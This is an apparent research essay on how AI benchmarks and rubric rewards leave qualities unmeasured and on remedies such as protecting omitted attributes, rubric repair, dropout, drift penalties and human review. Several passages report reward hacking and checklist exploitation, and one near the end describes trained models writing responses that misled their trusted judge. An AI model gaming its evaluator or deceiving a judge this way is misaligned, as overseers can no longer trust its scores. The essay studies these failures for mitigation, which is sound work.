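Comparing models in everyday use is difficult because people who adopt a new model early differ from those who don't, and may give it harder work. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) got around this problem by studying what happened when a new model became unavailable to all its users. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, against 80.0% for Fable 5.

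Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in those first three days, and a control group of 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The main outcome was the share of pull requests merged within seven days. Hua compared each developer's results with and without access to Fable 5, then subtracted the change in the control group over the same days. The method assumes that without the ban the two groups would have changed in the same way.

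The merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the data are compatible with a small loss, no effect or a modest gain. A check comparing two periods without Fable 5 gave a difference of −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which is larger in magnitude than the main estimate, so these comparisons are noisy. Many developers also didn't return to Fable 5 when they could, and its share of their pull requests fell from 82% before the ban to 27% afterwards. Adjusting for this gives an estimated gain of 2.7 points for pull requests that used it (−2.6 to +8.0).

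Five ordinary model upgrades in 2026 gave similar results. The new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro than their predecessors, but among 1,208 developers who switched, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Across six upgrades, including these five, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't (−4.9% to +10.2%). Because developers chose when to switch, this is weaker evidence than the ban, though the larger sample gives a narrower interval.

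A merge in this study means much less than it did in METR's. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the same developer who opened them, and 90% had no approval from any other account. A merge therefore shows that a developer considered the work finished, but is little evidence of whether a demanding reviewer would have accepted it. The merge rate also had little room to rise. Even during the ban, about 92% of the Fable 5 users' pull requests were merged within a week, so an increase at the upper end of Hua's interval would have closed about half the remaining gap to 100%.

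The sample is another reason for doubt. Hua could identify the model only when developers had left its name in the description, which they did in about 1% of merged pull requests made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. When Hua included all pull requests by the same developers, the estimate was +0.5 points. Giving each developer equal weight in that larger sample raised it to +3.6 points (+0.1 to +7.1). This was the only version of the merge-rate analysis of the ban that showed a statistically significant gain.

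Hua's main explanation is that developers mostly hand over tasks that the older models could already do. If so, the benchmark may measure a real ability that these developers seldom needed. Hua also suspects that the benchmark omits important parts of the job, such as working out what a vague request means or revising code after a review. The data show only that benchmark gains didn't carry over to the outcome Hua could observe. They can't distinguish between these explanations, and they don't show that any omitted quality got worse.

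A merge rate does not measure time saved, which is one benefit of AI models. Hua cites an experiment with assigned tasks in which each year of progress in AI models cut the time needed by about 8%. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says recent models seem to speed up software developers, whereas models from early 2025 had slowed experienced ones down. METR now considers its own trials unreliable because some developers declined to take part or held back certain work. It believes this made the measured gain smaller than the true one.

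### Do unmeasured qualities rise with the rest?

Leaving a quality out of benchmarks does much less harm if most of what improves a model improves it at everything. Scores on different benchmarks often rise together. According to Hua, Fable 5 also led Opus 4.8 by 6.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 1.6 on another coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Checklist training raised most of a small model's benchmark scores. Some researchers treat results like these as signs of a single general ability. Haupt and colleagues cite metabench, a short benchmark intended to measure that ability.

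In their model, a general ability would appear as an activity that raises many items at once. Suppose a unit of general training raises item 1 by g₁ and item 2 by g₂, at a cost of c. A weight of 1 on item 1 then raises item 2 by g₁g₂/c through this activity, which is positive whenever general training helps both. An omitted quality would benefit in the same way, by g₁g₃/c, where g₃ is the effect of general training on it.

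But the correlation between two benchmarks depends on g₁ and g₂ and gives no information about g₃. Scores on mathematics and coding could rise together while general training left honesty unchanged or reduced it. Benchmarks also favour qualities that are easy to check, and METR suggests that reinforcement learning with automatic checkers may improve those qualities most.

A correlation across models can also hide a shift in effort. A small laboratory might put 6 units of effort into measured qualities and 4 into unmeasured ones, while a larger laboratory puts in 14 and 6. The larger laboratory's models would be better on both, so measured and unmeasured qualities would correlate positively. Yet the unmeasured ones would get 30% of its effort instead of 40%, which may be too little. Rising scores on every quality are evidence against the claim that unmeasured qualities decline, but not against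 the weaker claim that they get too little effort.

In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) treat a benchmark score as the sum of a system's underlying quality, a bias and some noise. Leaked questions and training aimed at the test add to the bias, and the benchmark becomes less informative as systems solve its easier questions. Their model could explain a failure to transfer such as Hua's, because a laboratory can raise the bias without raising the quality. But it includes only one quality, so it can't represent a laboratory neglecting one quality to improve another.

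When researchers have measured omitted qualities separately, the results have varied by quality. Across the five models METR tested, the share of code that maintainers would accept rose along with the test scores, though perhaps more slowly. METR also saw models make partial progress on writing documentation and their own tests, and thought such qualities might lag behind but be improving at a similar pace. In the checklist experiments, by contrast, medical answers became less appropriate even though most benchmark scores rose. General coding skill may help a model write code that is readable as well as working, but knowing more medicine does not make an answer shorter or put the urgent advice first.

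## What reduces the neglect of omitted dimensions?

Developers can't rely on general progress to improve the qualities a score leaves out. The omission argument depends on three premises: the score covers only some qualities, resources can move away from the others, and the system optimises for the score. Each remedy weakens one of these premises but has a drawback.

### Protect what the score omits

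Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a system that must keep each omitted attribute at its current level, so it can't move resources away from them. The proxy is the principal's own utility function with the omitted attributes fixed at those levels. Because the levels never change, the proxy always equals the true utility, so increasing the proxy also increases the true utility (Proposition 2).

Their content recommender example shows how this protection limits improvement. Suppose revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being start at 1, 3, 6 and 7.35. The squares of these values use up the allowance of 100, and the values total 17.35 out of a possible 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality and the other two stay fixed, the system can only even out the first two, at 2.24 each. This raises the total to 17.82, less than a fifth of the possible gain. Without the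 protection, fully optimising the same proxy would cut the total to 14.1.

Telling a system what to leave alone is harder because, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept, the omitted attributes are presumably numerous and unknown. Some researchers they cite therefore penalise changes to the world as a whole, for instance by comparing it with how it would have been without the AI system. Such a penalty can protect qualities nobody has listed, but it also discourages changes people want. How well it protects those qualities depends on how it measures change. For example, moving the emergency advice from the first line of a medical answer to the last hardly changes the text, but it could matter a great deal to the patient.

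### Revise the proxy as conditions change

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let the omitted attributes change, but have the principal inspect the world at regular intervals. At each inspection, the principal can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off.

Without further assumptions, inspections don't guarantee any improvement. Before the first inspection, a system might destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a named one. The best result the principal can guarantee is therefore no change, by switching the system off immediately (Proposition 3).

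Theorem 3 assumes that the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only as far as it must to raise a named one. The proxy should then name the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra utility an attribute gives relative to the allowance it uses. Close to the current state, any efficient gain in that proxy also benefits the principal.

In the recommender, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level, so the four sensitivities start at about 0.50, 0.17, 0.08 and 0.07. A proxy limited to two attributes should therefore start by including revenue and engagement quality. A small increase in well-being would be worth no more than an equal increase in revenue, but would use 7.35 times as much of the allowance.

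Suppose the system raises the two named attributes by equal amounts and lowers the other two by equal amounts. When the levels reach 3.02, 5.02, 5.02 and 6.37, the total is 19.42. Engagement quality is then no more sensitive than diversity, so any further exchange of one for the other would be a loss. The principal should then name revenue alone. If the system raises revenue and lowers the other three by equal amounts, the levels reach 4.63, 4.63, 4.63 and 5.98, for a total of 19.86. Three attributes are now equally sensitive, and any two-attribute proxy must omit at least one of them. The system might take resources from that one instead of from well-being, so the guarantee ends just short of the best state.

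Proposition 4 also requires the system to change the world slowly enough to stay within the region where gains are guaranteed until the next inspection. The principal must still be able to change the proxy, so the system must not obstruct revisions.

Proposition 5 combines revising the proxy with protecting the attributes it omits. Each revised proxy includes the most and the least sensitive attributes while the others stay fixed, and repeating this leads to the best state. In the table, the system finishes each exchange before the next revision.

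| Attributes in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7.35 | 17.35 |
| Revenue, well-being | 5.24 | 3 | 6 | 5.24 | 19.49 |
| Engagement quality, diversity | 5.24 | 4.74 | 4.74 | 5.24 | 19.97 |
| Revenue, engagement quality | 5 | 5 | 4.74 | 5.24 | 19.99 |
| Diversity, well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20.00 |

To choose these proxies, the principal has to know all four sensitivities, including that of well-being, the hardest to measure. Revision therefore suits a principal who knows everything that matters but can score only a few things at a time, and it does not help with a quality nobody has thought of.

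### Search for missing criteria

Another remedy is to add the missing qualities to the score, which requires finding them first. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search. A language model writes a checklist, and an attacker model tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault. In one example, a checklist gave full marks to an answer that correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia. A judge that can't see the checklist decides whether the fault is real and serious. If it is, a repair model revises the checklist, and the system keeps the revision only if the faulty answer loses points and a reviewer model approves. The cycle runs at most seven times.

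Yang and colleagues tested the checklists on pairs of answers, one better than the other. The repaired checklists scored the better answer higher in 77.1% of pairs, compared with 70.1% for the original checklists and 74.0% for the best rival method. When the attacker only described possible faults, without writing a faulty answer, the figure was 71.7%.

They also trained three small models on 2,000 user questions. Repaired checklists gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On HealthBench's physician-written criteria, which were not used in training, all three models improved on all five qualities tested. For Qwen3-4B, the average rose from 35.3 to 37.9. But training on the original checklists also raised it, to 36.0, so the original checklists did little harm on this measure.

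The main weakness is that one language model played every role in writing and repairing the checklists. If the model can't recognise a fault, it is unlikely to exploit it deliberately as the attacker or confirm it as the judge. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors can end up in the checklist.

Automated searches may also exclude what is hard to measure. *Rubricon* (2026) instructs a model extending a checklist to skip issues that are vague, purely stylistic or not objectively gradable. This keeps the checklist reliable but could leave out qualities such as tact or a sense of proportion.

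Generated checklists also remain exploitable. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tested them on impossible tasks, where an honest answer should score higher than one written to exploit the checklist. On 45 selected tasks, every checklist generator had an exploitation rate of at least 36%. The exact rates are not very informative, though, because changing only the verification set-up moved one generator's rate from 33% to 76%.

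### Vary the criteria

*Rubric Dropout* keeps the same checklist but leaves a random share of its criteria out of the reward at each training step. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns points only some of the time.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub's medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models on separate questions with different checklists. The table shows Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. The late score is the average over steps 400 to 600.

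| Field | Criteria dropped | Best score | Late score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | none | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | none | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout did more to limit the later decline than to raise the best score. In science, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have produced a model 10 points better than the dropout model's late average. Dropping about 60% of the medical criteria gave a late score of 27.7, slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little.

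Almost every setting had only one training run. Two runs of medical training with 50% dropout on the 4-billion-parameter model had late scores of 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout, so some of the smaller gains could be chance. A variant that drops similar criteria together, so that a near-copy of a dropped criterion can't keep rewarding the same trick, scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout, but the 2.8-point gain is relative to the weaker of those two runs.

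Dropout doesn't directly reward a quality that none of the criteria mention, because no subset of them gives it any weight. It might help indirectly by reducing the reward for tricks such as padding. Late in science training without dropout, every answer ran to the length limit, while the dropout models kept more variety. In medicine, however, the largest model's pass rate on communication criteria rose only from 35.4% to 35.9% with half the criteria dropped. The stronger judge also used checklists, so the study can't show what happened to qualities that both sets of checklists omit.

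Varying the score can reduce neglect more when each score covers only part of a longer list of qualities. Suppose the client in the ten-hour example tosses a coin after receiving the report to decide whether to pay for accuracy or clarity. The writer's expected payment is half of √a + √c, which is highest when the writer splits the hours evenly, and the report is then worth 4.47. If the writer knows the result of the toss before starting, they spend all ten hours on the chosen quality, and the report is worth only 3.16. In both cases, the writer has no reason to work on a third quality that the client never pays for.

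If benchmark designers keep the questions secret or replace them regularly, laboratories can't train on the exact questions, so the score better reflects the ability it is meant to measure. But a secret accuracy test still measures only accuracy. Rotation reduces neglect of other qualities only if it brings them into the test and laboratories can't predict which will come next. Like reweighting a benchmark's questions, it can only redirect effort among qualities that someone has thought to test. Rotation also makes results harder to compare over time, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the questions.

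### Optimise less

A weaker incentive preserves more of a system's earlier behaviour, including good habits that nobody listed. For language models, this usually means a stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a common estimate of the penalty for each token:

β × (log-probability under the trained model − log-probability under the reference model)

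If training raises a token's probability from 20% to 60%, the estimated penalty for producing that token is β × ln 3, or about 1.1β, whether the change is good or bad.

Researchers disagree about its value. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) says that it significantly reduces reward hacking but restricts what the model can learn and can worsen the final result. Liu, Yu and colleagues found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) that it didn't improve performance, and they trained their models without it.

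The main runs in the medical experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had no such penalty. Adding a strong one prevented most of the fall in appropriateness but also removed about two thirds of the gain in rubric coverage.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the drift penalty slows training and that some developers have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. The paper instead proposes steering training towards flatter regions, based on the idea that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks, where a slightly different answer would get a much lower reward. This worked better than the penalty in the paper's tests, but the paper doesn't show that it avoids flat regions where the reward is wrong. Leaving a quality out of the evaluation can create such regions,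 because changing that quality doesn't change the score.

Developers can also stop training early if they know when to stop. *EvalStop* (2026) compares rules for stopping training jobs on a shared platform. Stopping at a fixed point halted 64.5% of healthy jobs. Stopping when the training loss levelled off missed more than 60% of the jobs with reward hacking and halted a quarter of the healthy ones. A rule based on a separate evaluation halted only 1.5% of healthy jobs, and 98.3% of the jobs it stopped had reward hacking.

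Such a rule, like the self-internalisation gap, misses a decline in anything it doesn't measure. Early stopping also works best when the gains come before the losses, as in the ordinary *Rubric Dropout* runs, where the medical score peaked around step 240. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell early, so a developer who waited for the full gain in rubric coverage would already have lost most of what early stopping was meant to protect.

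### Give the system the goal itself

An incomplete score would do less harm if the system cared about the whole goal. A university relies on the same idea when it hires people who love teaching. In Wang and Huang's model, a system that cares more about the whole goal has a lower λ, the alignment gap, which measures how far the system follows the score instead of the true goal.

They claim in Corollary 2 that reducing λ and improving coverage are complements, so developers should work on both together. They write this as

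∂²L / ∂κ∂λ > 0

where L is the value lost and κ is the share of dimensions the evaluation omits. They give an intuition for the claim but no proof, and the formula points the other way. It says that reducing λ helps more when κ is high, that is, when coverage is poor. Better coverage would then make a lower λ less valuable, which makes the two substitutes in the usual sense.

The following example, which isn't from the preprint, shows the difference. Three dimensions matter equally, the returns on each follow a square-root function, and the evaluation gives each dimension it covers its true weight. The table shows what share of the best possible value is lost.

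| λ | Loss if the evaluation covers one dimension | Loss if it covers two | Percentage points saved by better coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 31.4% | 14.5% | 16.9 |
| 0.5 | 5.7% | 3.8% | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | less than 0.1 |

Better coverage helps most when the system follows the score closely. At λ = 0, the system already chooses the best allocation, so extra coverage doesn't help. This partly contradicts Wang and Huang's intuition that extra coverage has high value when λ is low.

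Even the sign in the formula varies. In the earlier illustration with many tools and λ = 0.5, the loss was 5.7% when the evaluation covered about a third of the dimensions and 2.9% when it covered 8%. Reducing λ to zero would therefore have saved a smaller share of the value where coverage was worse. The corollary doesn't establish a reason to work on both, though developers may have other reasons to do so.

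Measuring progress would also be difficult. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing a system's behaviour with and without evaluation. But a model that learned to pad its answers during training may pad them whether or not it is being evaluated. The comparison would then show little difference, even though the score had shaped the model's behaviour in both cases.

It is also unclear how to instil a goal without relying on another incomplete score. Wang and Huang give reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of a method, but by their own account it produces the distortion. Imitation may avoid part of the problem, because a good answer can demonstrate qualities that nobody has named. In the medical experiments, the model trained by imitation did give more appropriate answers, even though a checklist had selected the examples it imitated. Imitation depends on finding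 good examples, and the model can also copy their faults.

### Ask people what the score has missed

Developers can't revise a proxy or add a criterion until somebody notices what is missing. They can find out by asking people to compare whole answers without seeing the checklist and explain their preferences, while keeping these assessments out of training. Even a vague complaint can help, as when OpenAI's expert testers felt that the sycophantic update was slightly off before any launch test tracked sycophancy.

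Human assessment is slow and expensive, especially when it needs doctors or experienced programmers. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) used a stronger AI model as a substitute and found that this can reveal when the training judge's scores have become too generous. But an AI substitute may overlook the same qualities as the training judge.

An outside assessment is informative partly because training hasn't adapted to it. Liu and colleagues show how an assessment can fail once it becomes the training target. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the trusted judge, trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, and then trained other models to score highly with the smaller judges. When the smaller judges gave scores without reasoning first, the trusted judge's scores exposed the problem, because they eventually fell while the training rewards kept rising.

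When the smaller judges also learned the trusted judge's reasoning, the trained models now scored very highly with the trusted judge, but by writing responses that misled it instead of doing the task. The same kind of response misled GPT-4.1, which judged a separate creative writing test. An 8-billion-parameter model beat the baseline on that test about 90% of the time. The researchers discovered the deception by reading the responses.

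Developers can also end up optimising for human assessors' ratings, as they did with the thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT. This can happen even without training on the ratings, if developers keep choosing the version that assessors like best. If they compare 20 equally good versions using an average rating with a typical random error of 2 points, the winner will appear, on average, about 3.7 points better than it is. Developers can reduce this problem by having one group of assessors find missing qualities and choose a version, then asking a new group to judge that version on new questions.
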